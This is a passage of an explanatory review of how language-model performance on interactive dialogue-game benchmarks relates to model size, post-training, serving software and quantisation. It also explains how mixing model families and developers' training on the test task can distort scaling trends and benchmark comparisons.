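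They used Kendall's rank correlation, which takes every pair of models and subtracts the share of pairs that two tests rank in opposite orders from the share that they rank in the same order. With the seven games averaged into one score, the published results for the eight models from 7B to 72B give these correlations:

| Ability | Average of the games | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
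| Working memory | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Emotional intelligence | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

Eight models form only 28 pairs. The largest contrast in the table, 0.64 against 0.36 for emotional intelligence, reflects a difference of four pairs. Game scores order 5 pairs differently from the emotional-intelligence test, and MMLU scores order 9 differently. A change in a few close scores could remove the difference.

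Size also produces much of the correlation. The three largest models take the top three places on every test in the table, which puts 15 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order on every test. Among the five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the game average has a correlation of 0 with instruction following, 0 with working memory and 0.2 with emotional intelligence. Three of these five have almost the same game average, so their order is partly chance. Still, these data do not show that instruction following or working memory explains why one small model plays better than another of similar size.

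### When models reason before each move

The models in this study played without first writing out their reasoning, which may have made the games harder for some of them than for others. An older benchmark, *GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), tests whether larger models keep their advantage when they do reason in writing. In it, 17 models played eight games against each other, including Othello, Connect 4, Texas hold 'em poker and a negotiation game. The prompts included the rules, strategic advice from human experts and instructions to solve two or three sub-problems before each move.

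Every pair of models played 20 matches of each game, and each model went first in half of them. The outcome score runs from −1 (losing everything) to 1 (winning everything). A second score, from 0 to 1, measures how often the model solved the sub-problems correctly. The overall score is the average of the two.

Lin and colleagues found that larger models beat smaller ones within every series. The three Llama 3.1 models scored −0.04 at 8 billion parameters, 0.25 at 70 billion and 0.31 at 405 billion. Written reasoning and expert advice evidently did not remove the effect of size. Most of the gain came between 8 and 70 billion parameters, where a roughly ninefold increase in size added 0.29. The further increase to 405 billion, almost sixfold, added only 0.06.

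Invalid moves contributed to the first gain. The 8B model rarely made a valid move in Checkers, and the researchers gave such models an outcome score of −0.5 for that game, far below the −0.01 of a player that chose valid moves at random. Outcomes also followed model size less consistently in single games than on average. Llama 70B scored higher than Llama 405B in tic-tac-toe (0.47 against 0.17) and Othello (0.20 against 0.11).

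The developers of most of the other series, such as GPT-4o and Claude, have not published parameter counts, so "larger" means the more expensive model in the series. Those comparisons support a general advantage for bigger models but provide little evidence of how much a given increase in size improves performance. The outcome scores also depend on the opponents, so adding several strong models would lower the other models' scores.

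### How many games make a stable ranking?

Seven or eight games are a small sample of what a model could play. *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) presents PlaySuite, a benchmark of 5,734 independently made video games from the websites itch.io and PyWeek. A model sees a screenshot, chooses a keyboard or mouse action, and then sees the result. The game pauses while the model thinks, so slow models aren't at a disadvantage.

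Since the games have no common score, another model, Qwen3.5-9B, is given a video of each run and lists the visible milestones. A fixed rule converts these into a level from 0 (no progress) to 4 (game completed). On 60 test videos, the resulting level was within one level of a human's rating in 90% of comparisons, and two humans' ratings were within one level of each other in 93%.

PlaySuite tested 14 open models, nine of which have 7 or 8 billion parameters. On the 5,630 itch.io games, the average progress of these nine ranged from 0.51 for OS-Atlas-Pro-7B to 0.82 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The larger Gemma 3 12B scored 0.49, below all nine. Size still had some relation to the results, as the smallest model, ShowUI-2B, scored lowest at 0.43. These results show that same-size models differ in interactive games, but PlaySuite has no static test for comparison, so it doesn't show whether they differ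 more in games than on benchmarks.

The spread also depends on whether the prompt includes a model's earlier moves. The scores above come from runs in which the prompt showed only the current state of the game, though most interaction involves some memory of earlier moves. When the prompt also included the model's last three observations and actions, the nine models ranged from 0.26 to 0.81, and their order changed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 0.82 to 0.41, while EvoCUA-8B, a model of nearly the same size built for operating computers, rose from 0.67 to 0.81.

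Varghese and colleagues tested how many games are needed to rank the models by repeatedly drawing random samples of itch.io games, ranking the 14 models on each sample, and comparing the result with the ranking from the full collection. They used the runs in which the models had no memory of earlier moves.

| Games in the sample | Median rank correlation with the full ranking | Samples that found the same top model |
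|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.846 | 49.0% |
| 200 | 0.937 | 55.5% |
| 500 | 0.969 | 70.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.987 | 87.5% |

Fifty games were enough for a rough ordering, but the best model came first only about half the time. The same top three appeared in 26% of the samples of 200 games and in 45.5% of those of 2,000. The top models were hard to separate because their scores in the full results were close. The first two scored 0.84 and 0.82, and the next three scored 0.71, 0.71 and 0.70, so third place was almost a tie. Such changes in order barely affect a rank correlation, since swapping two neighbours among 14 models lowers the usual (Spearman) correlation by only 0.004.

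These numbers do not apply directly to clembench, because each game has many episodes and the models in the study by Momentè and colleagues were much further apart. Playing more episodes of the same seven games would make each game's score more precise, but it would not reduce the uncertainty about whether Qwen 72B would have beaten Llama 70B on seven different games.

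## What makes models of the same size differ in interaction?

Models with the same number of parameters can differ in their training data, their post-training and the software that runs them. Bhavsar and colleagues were the first to study how such characteristics relate to performance in clembench's dialogue games. They ran the benchmark themselves and collected each model's parameter count, amount of training data and post-training methods where developers had published them, and used estimates for some proprietary models.

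Across 20 models, the logarithm of parameter count explained 57% of the variance in clemscore. Adding the amount of training data raised this to 67%, which is just a statistically significant improvement (p ≈ 0.03, calculated from the published F-statistics). With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the 57% is wide, from about 22% to 80%. The corresponding figures for static tests ranged from 12% to 67%, so clemscores do not look unusually hard to predict from size.

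Taboo scores improved steadily with model size, while Wordle scores began to rise only among very large models. No game showed a sudden jump at a particular size. The drawing game is harder to interpret because Bhavsar and colleagues write in their main text that only larger models can play it, but in the appendix they attribute the ability to special training data rather than size.

### Fifteen chat models from four base models

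Many of the models share a base model, so differences in their scores should mostly come from post-training. The table gives the results for the four base models that have several chat versions.

| Base model | Chat model | Games played (%) | Quality | Clemscore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Starling 7B beta | 30.9 | 21.3 | 6.56 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 37.1 | 21.6 | 8.01 |
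| Mistral 7B | OpenChat 3.5, January 2024 | 52.6 | 32.5 | 17.10 |
| Mistral 7B | OpenChat 3.5, December 2023 | 51.2 | 35.6 | 18.22 |
| Mistral 7B | OpenChat 3.5, first version | 63.5 | 37.2 | 23.64 |
| Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 70B Chat | 7.1 | 11.3 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 70B | Tulu 2 DPO | 49.8 | 25.4 | 12.62 |
| Llama 2 70B | WizardLM | 46.2 | 37.7 | 17.40 |
| Llama 2 70B | Sheep-duck | 41.2 | 52.2 | 21.50 |
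| Gemma 7B | Gemma 7B, February 2024 | 17.8 | 10.2 | 1.82 |
| Gemma 7B | Gemma 1.1 7B, April 2024 | 49.7 | 28.5 | 14.14 |
| Gemma 7B | CodeGemma 7B | 52.0 | 29.5 | 15.30 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mixtral Instruct | 47.6 | 17.2 | 8.17 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Nous Hermes 2 | 39.7 | 30.1 | 11.95 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Dolphin 2.5 | 46.4 | 32.6 | 15.10 |

Scores vary far more among chat models that share a base model than between base models. The choice of base model accounts for about 6% of the variance in the 15 scores, and the averages for each base range only from 10.4 (Gemma) to 14.7 (Mistral). Chat models built on Llama 2 70B score slightly lower on average than those built on Mistral 7B, which has a tenth as many parameters.

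If an analyst groups models by base, differences within a family can be as large as those between families, or larger. The problem remains if the analyst groups them by developer. Google released the two Gemma chat models two months apart, from the same base, and the second scored 12 points higher. A single model therefore represents its family poorly, and a comparison of "Gemma 7B" with "Mistral 7B" could favour either, depending on the versions.

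The base model still matters over a longer period. The four models in the table all date from 2023 or early 2024. Meta's next generation, Llama 3, scored 35.1 at 70 billion parameters and 20.0 at 8 billion when Bhavsar and colleagues ran it on their own computers. The 8B model's score was close to that of the best chat model built on Llama 2 70B.

Identifying which part of post-training caused the gaps is much harder. Starling's developer used a form of reinforcement learning called PPO, while OpenChat's used C-RLFT, which distinguishes better from worse training examples without people having to rank individual answers. The Llama 2 chat models also differ in their data. Bhavsar and colleagues conclude that a good mix of chat and reasoning data helps, but these models differ in several ways at once, and some developers did not publish their data.

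The three OpenChat versions are a closer comparison because the developer used the same base model and a similar method for each. The clemscore fell by 6.5 points from the first version to the last, even though the later versions did better on other benchmarks. They also learned to assess other models' answers and to use separate prompt formats for mathematics and general tasks. Bhavsar and colleagues suspect that these extra abilities displaced others because the model is so small, though they acknowledge this is speculation.

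### The same weights in different software

Two published scores can differ partly because people ran the models differently. Bhavsar and colleagues tested identical Llama 3 weights on their own computers and through three companies that host open models. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero in every case.

| Where the model ran | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
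|---|---|---|
| Groq | 39.34 | 17.79 |
| Together AI | 35.20 | 21.66 |
| The researchers' computers | 35.11 | 19.99 |
| Anyscale | 34.26 | 19.32 |

Across providers, the 70B model's scores differed by 5 points and the 8B model's by 4. Groq gave the best result for the larger model and the worst for the smaller one, so subtracting a constant cannot correct for the provider. The share of games played differed by less than 3 points, and most of the variation was in quality.

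Providers do not reveal all their settings, which makes the cause hard to find. They may add text to the prompt, penalize repeated words, or mishandle the marker that ends a model's turn. A popular version of Llama 3 had this last fault. Its settings stopped generation only at the end-of-text marker, but the model ended its turns with a different marker, so it kept writing after it had finished its reply, and the text quickly deteriorated. In clembench, such extra text can end a game.

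Compression can lower scores even more. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory but makes the weights less exact. Bhavsar and colleagues found that a 4-bit version of Llama 3 8B had a clemscore of 11.75, compared with 19.99 for the uncompressed model. It finished 55% of its games instead of 76%, and its quality score fell from 26 to 21. The compressed models also ran in different software, so compression may not explain the whole drop. Within that software, going from 8 bits to 4 lowered the 8B model's clemscore by 43% and the 70B model's by 14%. The 8-bit versions scored at least as high as the uncompressed models.

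Newer work has found similar problems on static tests. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared several programs for running models. Llama 3.1 8B scored ten percentage points lower on GSM8K, the school maths test, with Ollama than with the reference software. The models ranked in the same order in 19 of 20 combinations of program and benchmark, but their scores were far apart to begin with. *Token Arena* (2026) lists results from 19 services running gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%. The low scores came mainly from faster versions that use 8-bit arithmetic, so the good results for 8-bit models in clembench may not hold for every compression method.

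A gap of less than about five clemscore points between models run on different services is too small to interpret. Bhavsar and colleagues ran the benchmark on their own cluster, which avoids differences between providers but not faults in a model's published settings. The 1.5-point gap between Starling and Mistral's own chat model means little, and the 6.5-point decline in OpenChat is borderline. The 12-point gain between the Gemma releases and the 21-point range among the Llama 2 models are much stronger evidence of real differences.

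Smaller gaps can be meaningful when one team tests every model in the same way, but some noise remains. Li measured this noise by accident in 2026, when software faults kept two training stages from changing any weights, so three evaluations tested the same model. Its clemscores were 43.35, 43.85 and 44.09. The choice of games adds more uncertainty. The untuned Qwen3.5-2B scored 13.05 on a development set of 67 game episodes and 10.67 on the public games in a later evaluation.

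### Fine-tuning one family for conversation

Controlled experiments avoid much of this confusion by giving related models the same additional training. *The Oracle Has Spoken* (Chen, Babkin and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned five Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, separately on each of three sets of 10,000 conversations. Pythia suits this because all its sizes learned from the same data in the same order. Other language models rated each model's replies before and after the fine-tuning.

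The table shows two of the ratings. GPT-4 rated whether each reply followed the conventions of dialogue (turn-taking). Themis, an evaluator built on Llama 3 8B, used a five-point scale to rate how well each reply fitted the context.

| Pythia size | Turn-taking, before | Turn-taking, after | Context, before | Context, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 1.02 | 2.29 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| 410M | 1.24 | 5.08 | 1.03 | 3.05 |
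| 1.4B | 1.11 | 6.36 | 1.06 | 3.93 |
| 2.8B | 1.79 | 6.50 | 1.39 | 4.18 |
| 6.9B | 1.82 | 7.25 | 1.30 | 4.33 |

Size had only a mild effect before fine-tuning, because even the largest base model rarely replied as a conversation partner would. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect, and the tuned 410M model scored far above the untuned 6.9B model. Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning quickly saturates the scores in all but the smallest models.

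The effect of size depended on the measure. Between the 1.4B and 6.9B models, Themis's context ratings rose by only 0.4, but GPT-4's rating of whether the model recognised the user's intention rose from 6.4 to 7.6. Larger models also gained more from the same post-training, which raised the turn-taking score by 1.3 points in the 160M model and by 5.4 in the 6.9B model. A comparison of base models alone would therefore have hidden most of the effect of size.

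The ratings also measure something narrower than skill in a dialogue game. The evaluators judged single replies, not play over several turns. GPT-4's four ratings correlated at 0.90 or higher, which suggests they mostly captured one overall impression. Two simple word counts, the variety of words in a reply and its overlap with the prompt, explained 51% of the variance in turn-taking. Meanwhile, the models' average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks fell slightly.

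### Training a fixed model on games

Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025), in *PLAYPEN*, tested how far post-training can improve play itself. They started from the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and trained it on seven clembench games, including Taboo and Wordle. They then tested it on new instances of those games and on other games that it had not seen in training, such as Codenames and a text adventure. Three methods provided the training:

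- Supervised fine-tuning, or imitation, trained the model to reproduce successful games played by many different models.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) used pairs of successful and unsuccessful play, and made the successful version more likely. In one variant the pairs were whole dialogues, and in the other they were single turns.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) let the model play. It made eight attempts at each instance, a program scored them, and training then favoured what the model had done in the better attempts.

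The next table gives clemscores for the games and average scores for the static tests. The general questions come from BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. IFEval measures instruction following.

| Model and training | Seen games | Unseen games | General questions | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no extra training | 19.4 | 24.6 | 41.9 | 76.9 |
| 8B, imitation | 40.1 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 67.3 |
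| 8B, imitation and DPO on dialogues | 32.3 | 19.5 | 26.6 | 68.4 |
| 8B, imitation and DPO on turns | 33.3 | 21.0 | 29.0 | 70.8 |
| 8B, GRPO | 24.9 | 33.9 | 41.5 | 76.7 |
| 8B, imitation and GRPO | 24.3 | 31.8 | 42.8 | 75.8 |
| 70B, no extra training | 37.2 | 47.4 | 60.6 | 85.2 |
| 70B, imitation | 53.6 | 54.4 | 44.9 | 79.4 |

Imitation doubled the 8B model's score on the seen games, raising it above the untuned 70B model's. It slightly lowered the score on the unseen games and lowered the score on general questions by 12 points. GRPO helped less with the seen games, but it raised the unseen score by 9 points and barely changed the static test scores. That gain closed about 41% of the gap to the untuned 70B model.

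Most of GRPO's gain on unseen games came from the model finishing more of them. The share it finished rose from 55% to 67% and the quality score from 45 to 50, so completion accounts for about two-thirds of the proportional increase in clemscore. The model evidently learned something useful outside its training games, although part of that was a general habit of keeping to a format. Adding GRPO after imitation did more harm than the table suggests, because the average on a group of reasoning tests fell from 39 to 33.

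The effect of imitation also depended on size. It raised the 70B model's score on unseen games by 7 points but lowered the 8B model's by 2. Horst and colleagues lacked the computing resources to try GRPO on the larger model, so it is unknown whether practice would have helped that model more than imitation did.

### The LM Playschool Challenge

LM Playschool, a 2026 competition based on the same games, invited teams to improve any base model by any method. The organisers compared each entry with its own starting model on a private set of games. The usual development set contained 14 games and 430 static test questions. The untuned Qwen3.5-2B had a clemscore of 13.05 and a static score of 44.02 on that development set.

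Two teams published detailed accounts of how they trained this model. Huq and Madhyastha first trained it on complete successful games, then on single moves from such games, with more weight on short, clean replies. In the third stage, a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, graded some of the examples and wrote faulty replies for the small model to correct. Li also began by training the model to imitate successful games, but used the later stages to fix specific errors in Wordle.

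| Training of Qwen3.5-2B | Games played (%) | Quality | Clemscore | Static score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.95 | 42.15 | 13.05 | 44.02 |
| Li, imitation of whole games | 84.19 | 52.09 | 43.85 | 39.88 |
| Huq and Madhyastha, whole games | 85.60 | 53.46 | 45.76 | 39.74 |
| Huq and Madhyastha, single moves added | 83.77 | 63.65 | 53.32 | 41.61 |
| Huq and Madhyastha, larger model's help added | 83.30 | 68.57 | 57.12 | 42.68 |

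The first stages of the two projects produced closely matching results, which makes the finding more convincing. Imitating whole games nearly tripled the share of games the model finished and raised quality by about 10 points. The later stages of Huq and Madhyastha's training improved quality but barely changed the share of games finished. If the untuned model had finished 83% of its games at its original quality, it would have scored about 35, so by this estimate finishing more games accounts for roughly half of the 44-point gain.

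The size of the later gains is less certain. Training on single moves gave a clemscore of 46.18 when all moves counted equally and 53.32 when they were weighted. Most weights were either 0.85 or 1.00, so the weighting alone is unlikely to explain a 7-point difference. Huq and Madhyastha trained each version only once, and the development set is small, so some of the difference may be due to chance. In a fairer test of the larger model's contribution, which used the same 30,000 examples with and without its help, the scores differed by 2.4 points.

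### Better play or familiar games?

The organisers' final evaluation better tests whether the models had learned a general skill. Besides the public games, it used a hidden set with new instances of mostly familiar games and another with unfamiliar games. Li's table of results for all teams includes two entries by the team DAIR, which also trained Qwen3.5-2B.

| Qwen3.5 model | Public games | Hidden familiar set | Hidden unfamiliar games | Static score |
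|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, untuned | 10.67 | 13.41 | 3.72 | 44.24 |
| 4B, untuned | 26.66 | 34.02 | 17.99 | 51.33 |
| 9B, untuned | 31.91 | 41.12 | 24.91 | 53.90 |
| 27B, untuned | 60.30 | 64.34 | 43.51 | 65.05 |
| 2B, Li | 38.92 | 41.17 | 7.88 | 44.14 |
| 2B, Huq and Madhyastha | 46.66 | 46.26 | 10.25 | 42.30 |
| 2B, DAIR, imitation only | 46.01 | 46.57 | 15.62 | 44.35 |
| 2B, DAIR, imitation and DPO | 49.60 | 50.75 | 14.56 | 43.53 |

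All four tuned 2B models beat the untuned 9B model on the familiar public games, but none of them matched even the untuned 4B model on the unfamiliar games. Most of the gain from the extra training therefore seems to be specific to the games in the training data.

The official score for the hidden familiar set includes five static benchmarks as well as 16 games. Calculated from Li's results for the games alone, the clemscore rose from about 7 to 40, a larger gain than the official increase from 13 to 41. The share of these games that the model finished rose from 31% to 78%, and quality rose from 22 to 52. The model had therefore learned to play the familiar games better as well as to follow their formats, even with new words, grids and maps.

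In the unfamiliar games, Li's model finished slightly fewer episodes than before, 33% instead of 35%. Its quality score rose from 11 to 24, a small gain, and 82.5% of the improvements across all the games came from three variants of Wordle, a game that Li had specifically targeted. The model never won a game of Sokoban or solved the Tower of Hanoi.

Seven of the eleven entries started from larger models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and all seven scored lower on the unfamiliar games than their starting models, by 1.4 to 13.5 points. Li found a similar pattern in a separate experiment with Qwen3.5-4B, where imitating 700 successful games by other models reduced the clemscore on the development set from 40.75 to 24.36. Imitation helps models that can barely take part, but it can lower the scores of those that already know how to play.

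Li's model had almost exactly the same overall static score after tuning, but its BIG-Bench Hard score rose from 0 to 30 while its IFEval score fell from 69 to 52. The untuned model probably scored zero on BIG-Bench Hard because the scoring program could not recognise the format of its answers. If so, the gain there was also partly a matter of format, and it hid a substantial loss in instruction following from the overall score.

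There is some evidence that skill at one game can carry over to another. In *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) trained 15 copies of Qwen3.5-4B, each on one player's role in one game, and compared only the quality of their play across all 15 roles. Training on games about space and grids transferred best, and sometimes improved play in a word game more than training on that game did. Transfer often worked in only one direction. Training to give instructions in the drawing game raised quality by 20 points for the describer in the reference game, but training as the describer lowered quality by 13 points for the instruction giver.

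These effects are less reliable than they look. The researchers set aside only 20 test instances for each role, so winning one more game could change a score by 5 points. The best result for each role is also likely to be partly luck, because it is the highest of 15 copies' results. The experiment makes some transfer between games plausible, but the challenge results are stronger evidence, and they indicate that current training produces little of it.

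## How does mixing model families distort a scaling trend?

Charts of benchmark scores often show a single trend line fitted to models from many developers. The slope of that line, the pooled slope, combines the effect of size with every other difference between developers of small models and developers of large ones. It can differ greatly from the gain one developer would get by building a larger version of the same model.

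### Two families with the same slope

Suppose two families, A and B, benefit equally from size. In each, a tenfold increase in parameters adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a correct answer. B is one unit ahead at every size, perhaps because its training data are better. With size in billions of parameters:

A: log-odds = −1 + 0.5 × log₁₀(size)

B: log-odds = 0 + 0.5 × log₁₀(size)

Both model families have a slope of 0.5, with intercepts of −1 and 0. The slope of a single line fitted to both families depends on which sizes each developer releases.

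| Releases | A's log-odds | B's log-odds | Pooled slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small, B large | 1B: −1.0; 10B: −0.5 | 10B: 0.5; 100B: 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A large, B small | 10B: −0.5; 100B: 0 | 1B: 0; 10B: 0.5 | 0 |

In the first row, the average log-odds is −1 at 1B, 0 at 10B and 1 at 100B, so the best-fit line rises by 1 for each tenfold increase in size. Although size has the same effect in the second row, the average there is 0 at every size, so the line is flat.

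Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and a simple formula gives its size:

pooled slope = true slope + family advantage × association of family with size

The family advantage is B's lead at equal size, which is 1. The association is the change in the share of B models for each tenfold increase in size. In the first row, that share is 0 at 1B, 0.5 at 10B and 1 at 100B, so the association is 0.5 and the pooled slope is 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.0. In the second row, the share falls at the same rate, so the pooled slope is 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0. If B's lead were larger than 1, the second slope would be negative, and bigger models would look worse even though both families improve with size.

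A line can fit the data well and still have the wrong slope. In the first row, the line explains 80% of the variance in log-odds, but its slope is twice the true one. Extended to 1,000B, it predicts log-odds of 2, or a score of 88%, compared with 82% from B's own trend and 62% from A's. Adding more models with the same pattern of releases would make the slope estimate look more precise without correcting it. The bias disappears only if the families cover the same range of sizes or if the analysis accounts for family.

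### What differs between families

Real families differ in many ways at once, and each omitted difference adds its own term to the formula. A difference that helps performance steepens the slope if it is more common among large models and flattens it if it is more common among small ones. The table gives the likely direction of each effect.

| Difference | Likely effect on the pooled slope | Reason |
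|---|---|---|
| Release date | Either | Steeper if the newest models are the largest, flatter if the chart compares old large models with new small ones |
| Tokens per parameter | Flatter | Developers train small models on many more tokens for their size |
| Data quality | Steeper | Developers that can afford very large models can often afford better data too |
| Distillation | Usually flatter | Small models learn from the outputs of stronger ones |
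| Post-training | Steeper | Flagship models tend to get the most work, and large models can gain more from it |
| Prompt template | Steeper | Strict formats cost small models more; a template that suits one family can push either way |
| Reasoning effort | Either | Steeper if only the large models reason at length, flatter if only the small ones do |

A different selection of models can reverse these tendencies. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) lists the dates, sizes and token counts of 56 base models. Averaged on a log scale, the 34 models from before November 2023 have 5.4 billion parameters and the 22 later ones have 4.4 billion, so release date would hardly bias a scaling slope fitted to all of them. But eight of the older models are from the Pythia family, and most of those are small. Without Pythia, the older models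 average 8.9 billion parameters, twice as many as the newer ones, so any advantage of newer models would flatten the slope.

The same list shows why tokens per parameter matter. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, about 29 per parameter, and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion, about 1,900 per parameter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well. Plotting this pair's scores against parameters suggests that a ninefold increase in size doesn't improve performance, but the two models nearly coincide when plotted against training compute, since Llama 2 70B used 8.4 × 10²³ operations and Llama 3 8B used 7.2 × 10²³.

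The number of training tokens can also vary within a family. In the first Llama family, the two larger models were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and the two smaller ones on 1 trillion, which makes size look more useful than it was. In Qwen2, the 0.5B model was trained on 12 trillion tokens and the 1.5B and 7B models on 7 trillion, which makes size look less useful than it was.

Distillation does not always help small models. In *V-GameGym*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 70 models to write 2,219 small video games in Python, and other models judged the code, screenshots and videos. Qwen3-8B wrote 738 games that scored at least 40 out of 100. DeepSeek's distilled model, which was trained from the same base on outputs of the large R1 model, wrote only 11. At 32 billion parameters, a similar distilled model did slightly better than Qwen's own chat model, with 556 games against 518.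 Here distillation would steepen the scaling trend, because it hurt the smaller model but not the larger one.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a single logarithmic curve to models from all families. The curve rises by about 290 games for each tenfold increase in parameters, assuming the logarithm is natural, which matches the scores of the smallest models. This slope is lower than that of a line fitted to either the six general-purpose Qwen2.5 chat models (about 360) or the six dense Qwen3 models (about 530). The difference is partly because gains shrink at large sizes, which these two families do not reach. Another reason is probably Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters but scored only 80 games.

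### Training on the test task

Model families differ in how much their training resembled the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this kind of preparation "training on the test task". It differs from contamination, in which the test questions themselves get into the training data. A model that has practised thousands of other multiple-choice questions has trained on the task of MMLU without seeing anything from MMLU. The researchers regard such practice as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it makes scores hard to compare when some families have done more of it than others.

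Developers fit pretraining data to benchmarks in several ways. Alibaba put instruction data into the pretraining of Qwen 1.5, and Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pretraining data as questions and answers. Google and Meta chose the data mixes for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking which ones improved benchmark results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that explicitly selects data to match benchmarks. It scores 10 million documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a classifier on those scores, and uses the classifier to filter the rest of the collection. Even the best-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the benchmark examples, so a family can gain from such selection without memorising any answers.

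The 56 base models have between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested them on MMLU and on GSM8K, the school maths test, and split them at November 2023 because technical reports began to mention these practices at about that time. They then fitted this equation:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × new

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is training compute, and c is the point where scores start to rise above guessing. The variable "new" is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the others, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. That lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

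Next, they trained every model on the same data, with three passes through it. For MMLU, the data was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K it was about 600,000 maths problems with solutions. Afterwards, the gap between newer and older models was about half a point on both tests and no longer statistically significant. The older models had gained much more from the training, sometimes rising more than ten points from the level of guessing.

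This alone does not prove that the newer models had practised more, since extra training might close a gap that had some other cause. Two further experiments strengthen the explanation. In one, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. After the copies and originals received the same further training, the copies' lead shrank to 0.6 points on each test.

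The other experiment changed only the format of the questions. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag normally use a "cloze" format, which compares the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer without showing it the options. Newer and older models did about equally well in that format. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice with lettered options, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Switching MMLU from multiple choice to cloze cut the gap there to 0.8 points. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models' lead came mostly from being better at multiple choice.

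Before fine-tuning on practice examples, Qwen 1.5 was clearly ahead of Llama 2, and every Pythia model scored about as well as guessing, so Pythia seemed to gain nothing from size. After fine-tuning, all three families followed nearly the same upward trend. Differences in earlier training on the task had affected the slope within Pythia as well as the gaps between families, so a slope within one family can also mislead if the whole family has had little training on the task. Among the older models, a log-linear fit of MMLU scores to compute explained 63% of the variance before fine-tuning and 95% after fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples.

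Equal practice did not remove the gap on every test. For the five newer benchmarks in the next table, the researchers reused the two sets of practice data without adapting them.

| Benchmark | Content | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | Long reasoning puzzles | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied reasoning tasks | 2.5 | 1.5 |
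| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition maths | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The remaining gaps on MMLU-Pro and MATH were statistically significant. The MMLU-Pro gap may be partly due to its ten answer options, since the practice questions mostly had four. With six wrong options removed from each question, the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. The gap on MATH may be partly due to its less familiar mathematical notation. These explanations are plausible, but the results don't rule out a real improvement in the newer models on harder problems.

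### What equal fine-tuning can hide

If every model is given the same practice before a test, the test measures how well each model performs after that practice rather than as released. Suppose a developer had taught its model a useful way of solving maths problems, and the practice data taught the other models the same method. The developer's real advantage would disappear from the results. Someone who plans to fine-tune a model for a particular job may still prefer scores taken after practice, but someone who will use the model as released needs scores taken without it.

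The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a smaller lasting advantage. In a separate causal analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated how much of the newer models' lead came from anything other than practice. The estimate was 0.0 points on GSM8K, with a standard error of 3.2 (95% confidence interval about −6 to 6), and −0.4 points on MMLU, with a standard error of 0.9 (about −2 to 1). Practice evidently explains most of the original 19-point gap on GSM8K, but a real lead of several points could remain.

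The procedure might also be unfair to newer models. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that OLMo-1B performed worse after instruction tuning once its pretraining had passed 2.5 trillion tokens, though OLMo-7B did not at up to 3 trillion. Newer small models are often trained on more tokens than this. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw accuracy fall after fine-tuning in the Qwen2 models and four others, including Llama 3 8B, and used a lower learning rate for them. To check for unfairness, they gave each newer model the best of five learning rates for MMLU and left the older models' settings unchanged. The newer models went from half a point behind the older ones to half a point ahead, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the MMLU result. The researchers did not run this check on GSM8K.

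Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tested the idea with a different kind of practice. Each model first trained on one example with a known answer. It then answered the benchmark's questions many times and received a reward for agreeing with its own most common answer, so it never saw the correct answers. In published results, models that various teams had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B led that base model by 27 points on average. After this training, the gap almost vanished. Only a version that DeepSeek had distilled from a stronger model kept its lead, which suggests that some real advantages can remain after equal practice.

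When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned a 1.5B model on 1,000 examples from one of four collections, its accuracy on 500 maths problems differed by more than 16 points between collections. Their own method uses a single example, and accuracy varied by less than one point across random choices of that example. An evaluator who fine-tunes all models on one collection may therefore favour the families whose earlier training fits it best.

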